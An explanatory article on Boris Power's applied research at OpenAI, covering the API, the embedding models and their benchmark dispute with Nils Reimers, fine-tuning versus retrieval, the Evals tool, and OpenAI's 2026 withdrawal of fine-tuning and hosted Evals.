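# Boris Power's applied research at OpenAI: turning models into products through the API

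## Boris Power's role and what his group does

Boris Power leads applied research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models. His group works on making existing models useful in products and finding out where they fail in use. The fullest account of how it does this is *OpenAI’s Boris Power On Empowering the Engineer and the Implications of ChatGPT*, a spring 2023 conference interview by Aparna Dhinakaran for Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Power said his team dealt more directly with real-world uses than any other, and that it wanted to understand the boundary between what the models can do and what they are not quite good enough for yet.

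Somebody has to look for that boundary because a new model does not come with a list of the jobs it can do reliably enough to sell. Its makers know how well it predicts text and how it scores on exams, but those figures don't show whether it can sort a bank's complaint letters. The model's own confidence is not much help either. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong. Before the further training that turned it into a usable assistant, the probabilities it gave its answers on a set of multiple-choice exam questions matched how often it was right. After that training, the match was clearly worse. So people have to try the model on the documents it would handle in the job and count its mistakes.

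### The API and its vocabulary

Most of this work passes through the API (application programming interface), which lets outside developers pay to use OpenAI's models. A developer's program sends text to a model running on OpenAI's machines and gets text back, without the developer ever receiving the model itself. OpenAI (2020) opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020, running models from the GPT-3 family, and described it as "text in, text out". Unlike most AI systems of the time, which did one job, it accepted virtually any task in English, though OpenAI said its success would generally depend on the task's complexity. By September, OpenAI (2020) was calling the API its first commercial product and reported tens of thousands of applications for access. It later dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries.

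OpenAI gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training: sales would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most companies to run, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused a model but could not recall one that people had already downloaded. The API also let OpenAI see what people were building. Before an application could go live, its developers had to answer questions about how open-ended it was, how risky it was, and who would use it.

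A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. *Key concepts*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, gives the average length as about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. For example, "the" is one token, while "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the request and the answer. Power compared it to a person's working memory. In 2023 he put GPT-3's window at 2,000 tokens, or three to four pages, and that of an experimental version of GPT-4 at 32,000, or about fifty pages. Later models have much larger windows.

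Prompting means steering a model with text, such as instructions or a few worked examples, without changing the model itself. In fine-tuning, OpenAI trains an existing model further on examples of one task, which changes its weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a piece of code, and items with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Developers use embeddings for retrieval, which means finding the relevant passages in a large collection and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Power said that if you embedded every book in a library and fetched the chapters relevant to a question, the fifty-page limit would matter much less, provided the fetching worked well. An eval is a repeatable test of a model on a defined task.

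### Career and titles

Power's interest in AI began with games. He played chess when he was younger and spent a lot of time analysing lines with a computer. He programmed in high school and then studied AI at the University of Edinburgh. He started a PhD on the board game Go, using an approach he describes as very similar to that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He left the PhD unfinished because he enjoyed applications more.

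In the interview, he says he next worked as a data scientist, software engineer and machine learning consultant. The Org's *Boris Power*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, names some of his employers. He worked at the travel-search company Skyscanner and at the consultancy Mudano, where he was lead data scientist, and then at Accenture, which bought Mudano and made him a senior manager. He was an early user of GPT-3 and wanted to work out what it could change in finance.

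Power joined OpenAI "just over two years" before the interview. He also says ChatGPT launched five months earlier, so the interview must date from about April 2023 and his arrival from early 2021, when the API was less than a year old. He had therefore tried to build on GPT-3 from outside OpenAI before he began advising others doing the same.

Sources since then have described his role differently. In 2023 Power said that he was on the applied research team and that his own team within it was Partnerships Research. A speaker biography that SynBioBeta, a synthetic-biology conference, had online in 2025 lists him as leading Applied Research and advising the OpenAI Startup Fund. But in August of that year OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), about a protein-design project with the company Retro Biosciences, introduced him as the person who "leads research partnerships at OpenAI".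 The Org listed him as Head of Applied Research in February 2026, as did his X profile in June 2026. He probably leads applied research as a whole, which still includes partnerships, and OpenAI mentioned only the part relevant to the project. His title may have changed since June 2026, the date of the latest record.

Power's group is easily confused with Applied AI Engineering, which helps customers build systems on the API and deploy them. OpenAI (2026) presented that group at an online event in August with its head, Bonnie Chatterjee. Judging by the two descriptions, Chatterjee's engineers are responsible for delivering a working product to the customer, while Power's team, at least as he described it in 2023, worked with customers to learn about the model.

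### The feedback loop

Power says his team works directly with developers, gives advice, sees what succeeds and what doesn't, and tries the difficult parts itself, sometimes with a bit of fine-tuning. From this, it learns what the current model can do, which helps OpenAI's researchers extend those abilities. It also lets the team show other developers, through examples, how difficult a task to attempt, so that they don't begin with something trivial or hopeless. The examples go into the OpenAI Cookbook, a public collection of code and guides, and OpenAI collects hard cases from outsiders through its Evals tool.

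In an invented example, an insurer wants a system that reads claim letters, pulls out the policy number and the date of the damage, and decides whether the policy covers the damage. The team takes 200 old letters for which the insurer already knows the answers and writes a prompt. The model gets the number and date right in 198 letters and the coverage decision right in 150.

Somebody then has to read the fifty wrong decisions. In twenty of them, say, the deciding clause was in a part of the policy missing from the prompt, which retrieval can fix. Ten more come from ambiguous instructions, which a better prompt can fix. In the remaining twenty, the model had the right clause but still drew the wrong conclusion. Researchers need to hear about those cases, which also make a good eval because anyone can rerun them on the next model. Meanwhile, the insurer can launch the part that works and leave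 coverage decisions to a claims handler, who can start from the model's draft. An example written for other developers would show them how to extract dates from letters, without encouraging them to automate coverage decisions.

In 2023, Power generally advised leaving the verdict to a person. He thought law, medicine and accounting were promising fields partly because their clients already pay a lot for expert work and an expert would be there to check the output. He also expected people to hold language models to a much higher standard than they hold each other, as they do with self-driving cars, and he approved of that. The boundary therefore depends on the use as much as on the model. An error rate of one in a hundred may be fine for a date that a clerk will recheck, but unacceptable for a payment that goes out automatically.

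In the interview, Power made a judgement of this kind about agents, which are systems that let a model plan and carry out a chain of steps by itself. In the spring of 2023, an open-source agent called Auto-GPT was the most talked-about project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Power had gone through the demonstrations and tried it himself, and he called agents over-hyped for the moment. He said that either GPT-4 could already do the task with a good prompt, or the chain was brittle, with a few mistakes at each stage. Even a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, if it never corrects itself, will complete a ten-step chain correctly only about 60% of the time. Power added that the models might be good enough in a year or two.

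Agents are now a large part of what OpenAI sells. OpenAI's job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, API & Power Users*, online in October 2026, is for a team that trains the agents in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. It is also the plainest written description of the feedback loop. The new hire might build evals from developers' real workflows, then turn the failures into training data and shipped improvements. The advertisement does not mention Power, and it is not public whether the team has any connection with his.

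There is less evidence from Power's own early years that customers' problems changed how OpenAI trained its models. Before he arrived, OpenAI had already promised in its 2020 launch post to work closely with partners to see what problems came up in real use, and to let this guide later deployments. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists Power with Andrew Kondrich, Joe Palermo and Ted Sanders under evaluations of real-world use cases, and as one of 21 people under capability evaluations. So someone who spent his days with customers helped test GPT-4, but the credits don't show which customers' failures, if any, changed how OpenAI trained it.

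### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about Power's own views comes from that one interview. The other sources are publications he signed with many others, a few short biographies, and social media posts.

The interview survives as a machine-made transcript, which sometimes attributes words to the wrong speaker. A question about hallucinations (a model's confident inventions) appears under Power's name, directly before his answer to it, and part of what he said about early customers appears under Dhinakaran's. "Fraud" is transcribed as "Broad". A careful reader can usually correct these errors from context, but wrong numbers are harder to catch. The transcript gives GPT-2 a context window of 512 tokens, which was the first GPT's limit; GPT-2's was 1,024. Power may have misspoken, or the software may have mistranscribed him. OpenAI's published measurements are more reliable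 where they exist. For instance, Power said that hallucinations were becoming rarer with every new version; according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

Power told Dhinakaran that "we" open-sourced Evals. He most likely meant his team or the company, because OpenAI credits ten people with that library in the technical report, including Kondrich and Sanders but not Power.

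He was also speaking as an OpenAI employee to an audience of possible customers. When he argued that the most capable models should stay behind an API, where OpenAI can watch for misuse, he was defending his employer's business as well as a view about safety. Dhinakaran had conceded beforehand that it might be a biased question to ask him. His remarks that didn't serve OpenAI's commercial interests are easier to take at face value. He played down agents when they were advertising GPT-4 all over the internet, and he told developers that prompting usually gets them to a working product sooner than fine-tuning, which OpenAI charges for.

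## Embeddings: how they work and how they were tested

In January 2022, about a year after he joined OpenAI, Power helped launch embeddings as a product. He signed the announcement, *Introducing text and code embeddings* (OpenAI, 2022), with Arvind Neelakantan, Lilian Weng and Joanne Jang. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published a day earlier, describes how the team trained and tested the models. Power is one of its 25 authors. Neither publication specifies who did what, so credit for the results belongs to the team.

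Developers already had GPT-3, but it was a poor fit for search. GPT-3 writes text one token at a time, and its information about a passage is spread across many sets of internal numbers. In a talk for Scale, which supplies AI training data, Neelakantan said that OpenAI hadn't optimised GPT-3 to condense a text into a single vector (a list of numbers), and that his team thought programmers would want one. With vectors, a company with a million documents can embed each one once and store the results. When a query comes in, the company embeds only the query and compares its vector with the stored ones using fast arithmetic.

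Developers had been trying the models since 2021 in a free public beta, which OpenAI opened with the forum post *Introducing Embeddings*. One developer replied that search was much better after switching from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, even with Ada, the smallest model.

### How the training works

Training needs pairs of texts that belong together, and Neelakantan and colleagues found them without paying anyone to label data. For text, they used neighbouring passages from the internet. For code, they paired the short description programmers write at the top of a function with the function itself. Training on these pairs alone was not enough, so the team started from models OpenAI had already trained, GPT-3 for text and the code-writing model Codex for code.

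To embed a text, the software adds a start marker before it and an end marker after it, then runs it through the model. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so the end marker comes after everything else. The embedding is the list of numbers that the last layer produces at the end marker. The smallest text model, with 300 million weights, produces 1,024 numbers, and the largest, with 175 billion, produces 12,288.

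Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings $v_x$ and $v_y$ are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{v_x\cdot v_y}{\lVert v_x\rVert\,\lVert v_y\rVert}$$

Training runs through the pairs in large batches. If a batch holds $M$ pairs, the software computes the similarity of every first text $x_i$ to every second text $y_j$, including those from other pairs. The second texts from other pairs serve as negatives, meaning examples of what does not match. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For the text $x_i$ it is

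$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s_{ij}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\text{sim}(x_i,y_j)\cdot e^{\tau}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true partner out of all $M$ candidates, and $e^{\tau}$ is a scaling factor that the model also learns during training. The team calculates the same loss in the other direction, matching each second text to the first texts, and averages the two losses.

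Suppose a text in a batch of three has a similarity of 0.8 to its true partner and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. With a scaling factor of 10, the scores are 8, 2 and 1. The true partner gets a probability of $e^8/(e^8+e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.997, and the loss is about 0.003, so there is almost nothing left to learn from this row. If the similarity of 0.2 were 0.7 instead, the probability would drop to 0.73 and the loss would rise to about 0.31, roughly ninety times as much.

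The model therefore learns from near misses like that, but a small random batch of internet passages contains few of them. A bigger batch is likely to contain more. When Neelakantan and colleagues raised the batch size for their smallest model from 1,536 to 12,288, its score on a set of search questions rose from 71.4 to 84.7.

### Benchmark results

OpenAI's headline figures were relative gains over earlier methods, all but one of which had also learned without human-labelled examples. For classification, the team trained a simple linear classifier (a "linear probe") on the unchanged embeddings for seven tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The search tests covered 4 million passages in MS MARCO and 21 million Wikipedia passages in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In the code test, the model was given a description in English and had to pick the matching function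 out of 1,000.

| Test | Earlier method and score | OpenAI's best score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 7 tasks | DeCLUTR, 88.3 | 91.8 | +4% |
| Same, against a method trained on labelled data | SimCSE, 90.2 | 91.8 | +1.8% |
| MS MARCO | BM25, 18.4 | 22.7 | +23.4% |
| Natural Questions | Contriever, 67.2 | 78.8 | +17.3% (14.7% in the paper) |
| TriviaQA | Contriever, 74.2 | 82.1 | +10.6% |
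| Code search | GraphCodeBERT, 77.4 | 93.5 | +20.8% |
| Sentence similarity | SimCSE, 79.8 | 71.1 | −10.9% |

The 14.7% for Natural Questions is probably a mistake, because it is the gain over 68.7, the score of OpenAI's own second-smallest model. The TriviaQA figure overstates OpenAI's advance a little because it is measured against Contriever, the best earlier embedding method. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored 76.4, and the gain over it is 7.5%. On MS MARCO, the best system trained on labelled examples of that task scored 44.3, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's model. OpenAI instead offered a single model that did fairly well at many tasks without extra training.

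Keyword search also did well on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from different fields. The keyword method BM25 averaged 47.6 over 11 of the tasks, while the best of OpenAI's models that had not trained on labelled search data averaged 44.2. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a labelled search dataset, OpenAI's largest model averaged 52.8, compared with 50.2 for Contriever fine-tuned on the same data. Three other methods, which need more computation for each query, scored within a point of OpenAI's model.

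The models did clearly worse than earlier ones at rating how similar two sentences are. Neelakantan and colleagues argued that this task is poorly defined, since it is unclear whether sentences like "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" should count as similar. A sentence and its negation might both be relevant to a search, yet a similarity test could rate them as far apart. With longer training, the search and classification scores rose while the similarity scores fell. The team gave more weight to search and classification when choosing which versions to evaluate, because those had clearer real-world uses.

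### What customers reported

The launch post also includes results from three users. FineTune Learning, an education company, needed to find the textbook passages that match a learning objective. With one of OpenAI's mid-sized models, the right content was among the first five results 89.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Sentence-BERT, a free model from 2019. Human experts were still better, but took hours to do what the software did in seconds. Fabius, which analyses recorded customer calls, found twice as many examples of feature requests as it had with fuzzy keyword search, and six to ten times as many where the request had no obvious keyword. An astrophysics group at JetBrains Research sorted astronomical reports by source with 99.85% accuracy.

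These figures show that embeddings were useful on documents that no benchmark had covered, but not how much better OpenAI's models were than the alternatives. OpenAI did not publish how many objectives FineTune tested or how FineTune set up Sentence-BERT, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. A newer free model might also have closed part of the gap. Fabius's count includes no error rate, and extra examples help only if they are correct. The JetBrains figure has no baseline, and reports from different sources may differ so much in format that a simple rule could separate them. OpenAI also picked these customers for an announcement and had no reason to include any who were disappointed.

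### Reimers's criticism and the reply

Nils Reimers, one of the creators of Sentence-BERT, objected within days. He ran Sentence Transformers, a free library of embedding models, and asked in the title of an article whether OpenAI's embeddings were really a new state of the art. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning research, covered the dispute in a video that February. According to the video's description, which survives in Let's Play Index's *OpenAI Embeddings (and Controversy?!)*, Reimers found that much smaller open-source models often did better and would cost a fraction of what OpenAI charged.

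Neelakantan's reply to Kilcher addressed the testing but not the price. In response to doubts about the score on FiQA, a set of financial questions in BEIR, he said that code was available to reproduce the paper's result through the API. He said his team had left out six BEIR datasets because they were hard to obtain, as other researchers had done before. He also joked that he was working on time travel so he could cite papers from the future, apparently because critics had compared his models with later work.

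OpenAI's own figures support Reimers on price. An archived copy of OpenAI's embeddings guide, from after the next model's release, lists Davinci, the largest of the original models, at about six pages per dollar. At that rate, a company with a million pages would pay around $167,000 to embed them once. Users argued about the cost in *OpenAI Announces Text and Code Embeddings in the OpenAI API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One was annoyed by talk of "1 million times more expensive". Another thought the criticism was well grounded, especially on cost, but doubted that standard benchmarks predicted results on real data and thought every practitioner should build their own benchmarks.

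In an interview for the podcast Learning from Machine Learning, Reimers recalled that his first Sentence Transformers models beat Google's older Universal Sentence Encoder on all the usual benchmarks, but that Google's model was often much better when people tried both in their own applications. So his benchmark comparison with OpenAI does not show which model would have worked best for FineTune or Fabius. He also had a stake in the outcome because he maintained a free alternative.

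### Later models and their rivals

*New and improved embedding model* (December 2022) introduced OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which replaced five specialised models. It averaged 53.3 on BEIR, against Davinci's 52.8, and cost 99.8% less, so a dollar now paid for embedding about 3,000 pages. Its vectors had 1,536 numbers, an eighth of Davinci's, which made them cheaper to store, and it accepted texts four times as long. Davinci scored higher only in linear-probe classification. Eleven months earlier, Neelakantan and colleagues had found that larger text models scored better, but now most customers had no reason to pay for the largest.

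OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 2024) introduced the next generation, text-embedding-3. The larger of its two models raised the average on MIRACL, a test of search in many languages, from 31.4% to 54.9%. The smaller one cost two cents per million tokens, compared with about $200 for Davinci. Developers could also cut numbers off the end of a vector to save storage. Shortened to 256 numbers, the large model's vectors still beat full-length ones from ada-002 on MTEB, a broad benchmark of English tasks. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues had assembled the benchmark in *MTEB* (2022) from 58 datasets because researchers usually tested embeddings on only a few, all from one kind of task. OpenAI was now measuring its progress with a test that Reimers, its critic, had helped to build. Power's name is on neither of these two announcements.

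OpenAI's range then changed little. In May 2026 it still sold ada-002, which its *text-embedding-ada-002* page labelled an older model, and a June copy of its *Vector embeddings* guide used text-embedding-3-small in the sample code. Rivals had moved ahead. *MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) compared 93 models, including both versions of text-embedding-3, on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese. Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored highest, though the top six models' scores were too close to rank reliably. The six included a model that anyone can download and run.

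That evidence covers one language, but open models have also done well elsewhere. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, ran 26 embedding models on their own hardware, which ruled out OpenAI's. The best, the open-weight Octen-8B, completed all 37 tasks for 11 cents of computing time. Whatever the merits of Reimers's numbers in 2022, a developer in 2026 could get first-rate embeddings without paying for an API.

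### Retrieval

Search is Reimers's favourite use of embeddings, and he used Wikipedia's search bar to show why. When he asked it for the capital of the United States, the first result was about capital punishment, and the article on Washington, D.C. was not in the top twenty. Keyword search matches words, while embeddings can place a question close to the right article even when the two share few words.

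A retrieval system uses embeddings to find text for a language model. A developer splits a collection of text into passages, embeds each one and stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it with the same model, finds the passages with the highest cosine similarity and adds them to the prompt.

Power gave Arize the example of an essay on how two thinkers differ over free will. His method for getting around the context limit depended on very good retrieval. He also preferred retrieval to fine-tuning for teaching a model facts.

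That condition is demanding, because the language model never receives a passage that the search missed. Reimers pointed out that embeddings are bad at finding a particular phone number, since changing one digit makes it a different number but hardly changes the meaning. They also work poorly for names and products newer than their training data. Questions that take some reasoning to connect with their answers are difficult too, because the system computes each passage's vector before it receives the question.

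El Assadi and colleagues measured how much a language model can help embedding search by reordering the results. On BRIGHT, a set of reasoning-heavy searches, a strong embedding model scored 22.3 alone, and the score rose to 35.1 when a language model reordered the shortlist. On the more ordinary searches in BEIR, the embedding model scored 63.1 alone, while the best reordered list scored 60.3. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of questions users will ask before paying for reordering.

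Power also told Arize that embeddings were "massively underused". Beyond search, he suggested using them to group documents, detect fraud and spot new patterns in unstructured data. A company could also use them to monitor its own AI system, by embedding every input and output, watching how they shift over time, and checking the neighbours of any wrong answer for the same fault. He gave no usage figures, and he worked for a company that sold embeddings, but the claim is plausible for April 2023. Only four months earlier, a dollar had bought six pages of OpenAI's best embeddings, and few companies would embed all their traffic at that price.

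In the same answer, he expected language models to take over established machine learning jobs such as sentiment analysis. Three years later, El Assadi and colleagues found that embedding models were still better at classification, including sentiment. The best embedding model scored 90.8, against 85.2 for Google's language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favoured the embedding models because they had labelled examples to match against, while the language models had only instructions. Over all 37 tasks the two approaches were level, but running Gemini cost $154, about 1,400 times as much as running the embedding model Octen-8B.

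## Fine-tuning, the Cookbook and Evals: tools given to developers

When Arize's Dhinakaran asked Power how he kept up with the abilities that emerged in new models, Power said his team tried to open-source as much as it could. He gave Evals and the OpenAI Cookbook as examples.

The earliest entries in OpenAI's *Cookbook Archive*, a list of recipes more than three years old, are 17 recipes dated 10 March 2022. Fifteen of them involve embeddings, which OpenAI had launched that January, for tasks such as searching code, grouping texts and making recommendations. The archive names no authors, so it doesn't show whether Power wrote any of the recipes.

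Three of the March recipes are a series on fine-tuning a model to answer questions. In June, OpenAI added a recipe for answering questions by searching with embeddings. By the following spring, Power was recommending this method for factual questions.

### Teaching a model to tell baseball from hockey

Another March recipe, *Fine tuning classification example*, trains a small model to sort emails by sport. It is a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable code. OpenAI has since revised it, and the current version shows a training run from January 2024. The data are 1,197 old mailing-list emails, 597 about baseball and 600 about hockey. Each email becomes a prompt, and the name of the sport becomes the completion, the text the model should produce next.

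A preparation tool then makes four changes to the data. One removes 11 emails longer than 2,048 tokens, the most a training example should contain. Another adds a separator, a fixed string of line breaks and hash signs, to the end of every prompt. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so without a separator it might carry on writing the email. Because the same string comes before the answer in every example, the model learns to name a sport when it reaches that string. The developer has to add the separator to new emails too.

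The tool also puts a space in front of each answer, because most word tokens include the space before the word. It then splits the emails into a training set and a validation set that the model never trains on. A model can memorise its training examples, so only the validation set shows how well it will do on new emails.

Training took about eleven minutes. To classify an email, the developer asks the model for only one token, since "baseball" and "hockey" are one token each. The developer also sets the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from the choice of token, so the model always gives its most likely answer.

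OpenAI's text reports an accuracy of 99.6% and introduces a plot of validation accuracy. But the code beneath it plots training accuracy, which ended at 100%, and the validation columns in the printed results are empty. The 99.6% is probably left over from an earlier version, since the text still mentions an older model, ada, and a limit of 300 emails that the code no longer applies.

The reported accuracy of 99.6% is believable. The run took 2,844 steps, which would be three passes through 948 emails. That would leave 238 for validation, and one mistake in 238 gives 99.6%. With a test this small, the true error rate could easily be 2%. The task was also easy. The emails include the sender's name and address, so the model may partly have learned who writes about which sport, and OpenAI gives no score for a simpler method such as counting words. The notebook therefore shows that a cheap model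 can learn to sort these emails almost perfectly in a few minutes, but it is weak evidence about harder sorting jobs.

Accuracy on the validation set also doesn't measure how the model handles an email about neither sport. In *Understanding fine-tunning models and (mis)classification*, a forum user, luis.beltran, followed the recipe and then gave the model the text "Cristiano Ronaldo". The model returned "soccer", although he had expected only the two answers he had trained it on.

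Another user explained that a conventional classifier has one output for each category, so it can't output anything else. OpenAI's fine-tuning doesn't change the model's design, so the model still gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. Training only makes the two sports far more likely than the rest. For example, the notebook prints the two most likely tokens for one hockey email, and the second is "Hockey" with a capital H, at about one in six billion. "Baseball" is even less likely.

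"Soccer" was a better answer than either of the two expected sports, but it could break a program that expects only those two. The reply suggested training the model on a third category for everything else, or rejecting any output that doesn't closely match an expected label.

### Power's advice on when to fine-tune

In 2023, Power told developers to start with prompting because they could revise a prompt much faster than a fine-tuned model. A developer who dislikes a model's answers can change a sentence in the prompt and try again at once. With fine-tuning, they have to think of everything in advance, and a change of mind may mean correcting every training example. He thought this was usually too much extra work for a new product.

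He recommended fine-tuning for a company that had been optimising one well-defined metric for years and for which a half-percent improvement would matter a lot. Such a company knows the exact format of its inputs and outputs and has plenty of high-quality historical data, which its experts can improve. A small model fine-tuned on that data could be cheaper, faster and more accurate than a large one.

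The baseball classifier meets some of these conditions, with a fixed format and around a thousand labelled examples. A chatbot meant to know a company's internal handbook does not, and Power said people often misunderstood this case. He said fine-tuning on a knowledge base teaches a model the style very well but not the facts, which it may then make up. He advised retrieval instead.

### Can fine-tuning teach facts?

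*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this on the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold, using 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions in four areas. Two areas covered facts that were new to the models, either news from September 2024 or details about invented people. The other two replaced things the models already knew with revised medical guidelines or new names for functions in a popular code library.

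For each area, they trained the models on a sample of 50 to 150 questions, passing through them up to 30 times. Then they asked the same questions, followed by altered versions that a model could answer only if it had learned the fact, not just the wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from OpenAI's three models after whichever number of passes worked best.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
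|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News, date moved to the future | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented people, same question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Invented people, comparing two | 30 | 29 | 39 |
| Renamed functions, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |

All three models memorised the news questions perfectly, but GPT-4o could answer only about half of them when they were reworded. After learning that it was 103 degrees at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024, a model gave the same temperature for that date in 2030 instead of declining to answer. On questions such as which of two invented people was heavier, two of the models did no better than before training, and GPT-4o did only slightly better. Google's models could hardly memorise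 the new facts.

These results mostly support Power, but GPT-4o mini is an exception. It could answer nearly all the news questions in new wording, so it had learned more than a style. But it could not use what it had learned about two people to compare them. A company that wants a model to reason from its handbook would run into the same problem.

Wu and colleagues did not run retrieval on the same questions, so they can't show that it would have done better. They point out that retrieval can also fail, since a model may answer wrongly even when given the right passage. They also used the default settings, except for the number of passes, and the models are now two years old.

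A newer study supports Power's warning about invented facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen 3 4B, on answers to everyday questions. They kept the questions the same and varied how many of the facts in the answers the model had learned before fine-tuning. When it had already learned all of them, 51.8% of the claims in the short biographies it later wrote were correct. The figure was 39.5% when it had already learned half of them and 39.1% when it had learned none.

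Their explanation is that training on answers full of unfamiliar facts teaches a model to sound informed whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Some of the improvement came from refusals, though. The model trained on familiar facts refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with four for the model trained on unfamiliar facts, and made fewer correct claims in total.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Power. The researchers gave three open models multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' original training had ended. Each question required combining several facts. Without retrieval or fine-tuning, the models scored 28% to 33%, where guessing would score 25%. Retrieval raised this to 65% to 75%, but fine-tuning on questions and answers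 raised it to 81% to 88%.

However, the comparison favoured fine-tuning. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so the fine-tuned models had already practised on the material being tested. They had also practised choosing among four options, whereas the models using retrieval got three examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can mix up learning facts with learning a test's format.

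They also trained the models on the plain text of the articles, without any questions. This is closest to what a company does when it trains a model on its handbook, and it added only about four to seven percentage points. Power's advice therefore holds up for a company that only has documents to train on, but it was too sweeping for one that can write thousands of questions covering what its users will ask.

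### Evals

With Evals, Power's team asked outsiders for tasks that GPT-4 could not solve every time. A test that GPT-4 already gets completely right can't reveal any improvement in the next model, but one it sometimes fails helps locate the boundary his team was looking for. Developers had a reason to contribute, because OpenAI was more likely to notice a weakness that affected their product if it had a test for it.

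Marking the answers is simple when there is only one way to write them, as with "baseball" and "hockey", but harder when they are ordinary sentences. If the correct answer to a question about an insurance policy is "31 March" and the model writes "it runs out on the last day of March", a program that compares the two letter by letter will mark the model's answer as wrong.

Power described an eval in which a model marks the answers. The model receives the question, a description of the desired behaviour, a correct reference answer and the answer to be marked, then judges how good that answer is. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o this way because exact matching had rejected too many correct answers. A model can often mark answers to a question it couldn't have answered itself, since comparing two answers is easier than finding the right one. But it can't make up for a wrong reference answer, and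 it also makes mistakes, so somebody should check a sample by hand.

Power thought companies could monitor their products in a similar way after launch. A model would read each customer conversation and answer, say, the ten questions the company cared about. The company could then track the answers over time.

OpenAI later added a hosted Evals platform, where developers could set up and run tests through a dashboard or the API. In its guide to the platform, OpenAI describes writing evals as essential to building reliable applications, especially when a developer is switching to a new model. The guide now carries a notice that the platform is closing.

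### The withdrawals of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw both fine-tuning and the hosted Evals platform. No public source connects Power with either decision. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page about products it is retiring, gives the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose access to training |
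| 31 October 2026 | Existing evals become read-only |
| 30 November 2026 | The Evals dashboard and API shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |

OpenAI had made Evals read-only by mid-November. Gonzales (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* on 1 December that OpenAI had scheduled the closure for 30 November. The closure probably went ahead, but there is no public confirmation. Gonzales warned that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails, if a company's release process still shows a pass. The timetable covers the hosted service and does not mention the open-source library that Power talked about.

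For evals, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that developers can run on their own machines and that OpenAI (2026) calls more flexible. OpenAI also had a business interest in the switch, since it had announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). In *Deprecation notice*, a developer, cboisen, was following the migration guide and couldn't find the export button it described.

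OpenAI explained the end of fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting was now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. This went further than Power's 2023 argument that fine-tuning was good at style and format, because OpenAI now believed that a prompt could usually handle those too. Only a year earlier, in a report for businesses, it had compared a standard GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

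OpenAI may have partly caused the fall in demand. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said the only models left for ordinary fine-tuning were versions of GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Customers who wanted the best results had to choose between fine-tuning an old model and prompting a new one. The email also doesn't address the case Power thought strongest, in which a company with a settled metric and good data trains a small model that is cheaper to run.

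The same developer asked whether the money and computing time spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted. Another replied that fine-tuned models would keep working until OpenAI retired their base models, and expected six months' notice. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless there are safety or legal concerns. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use it for eight days.

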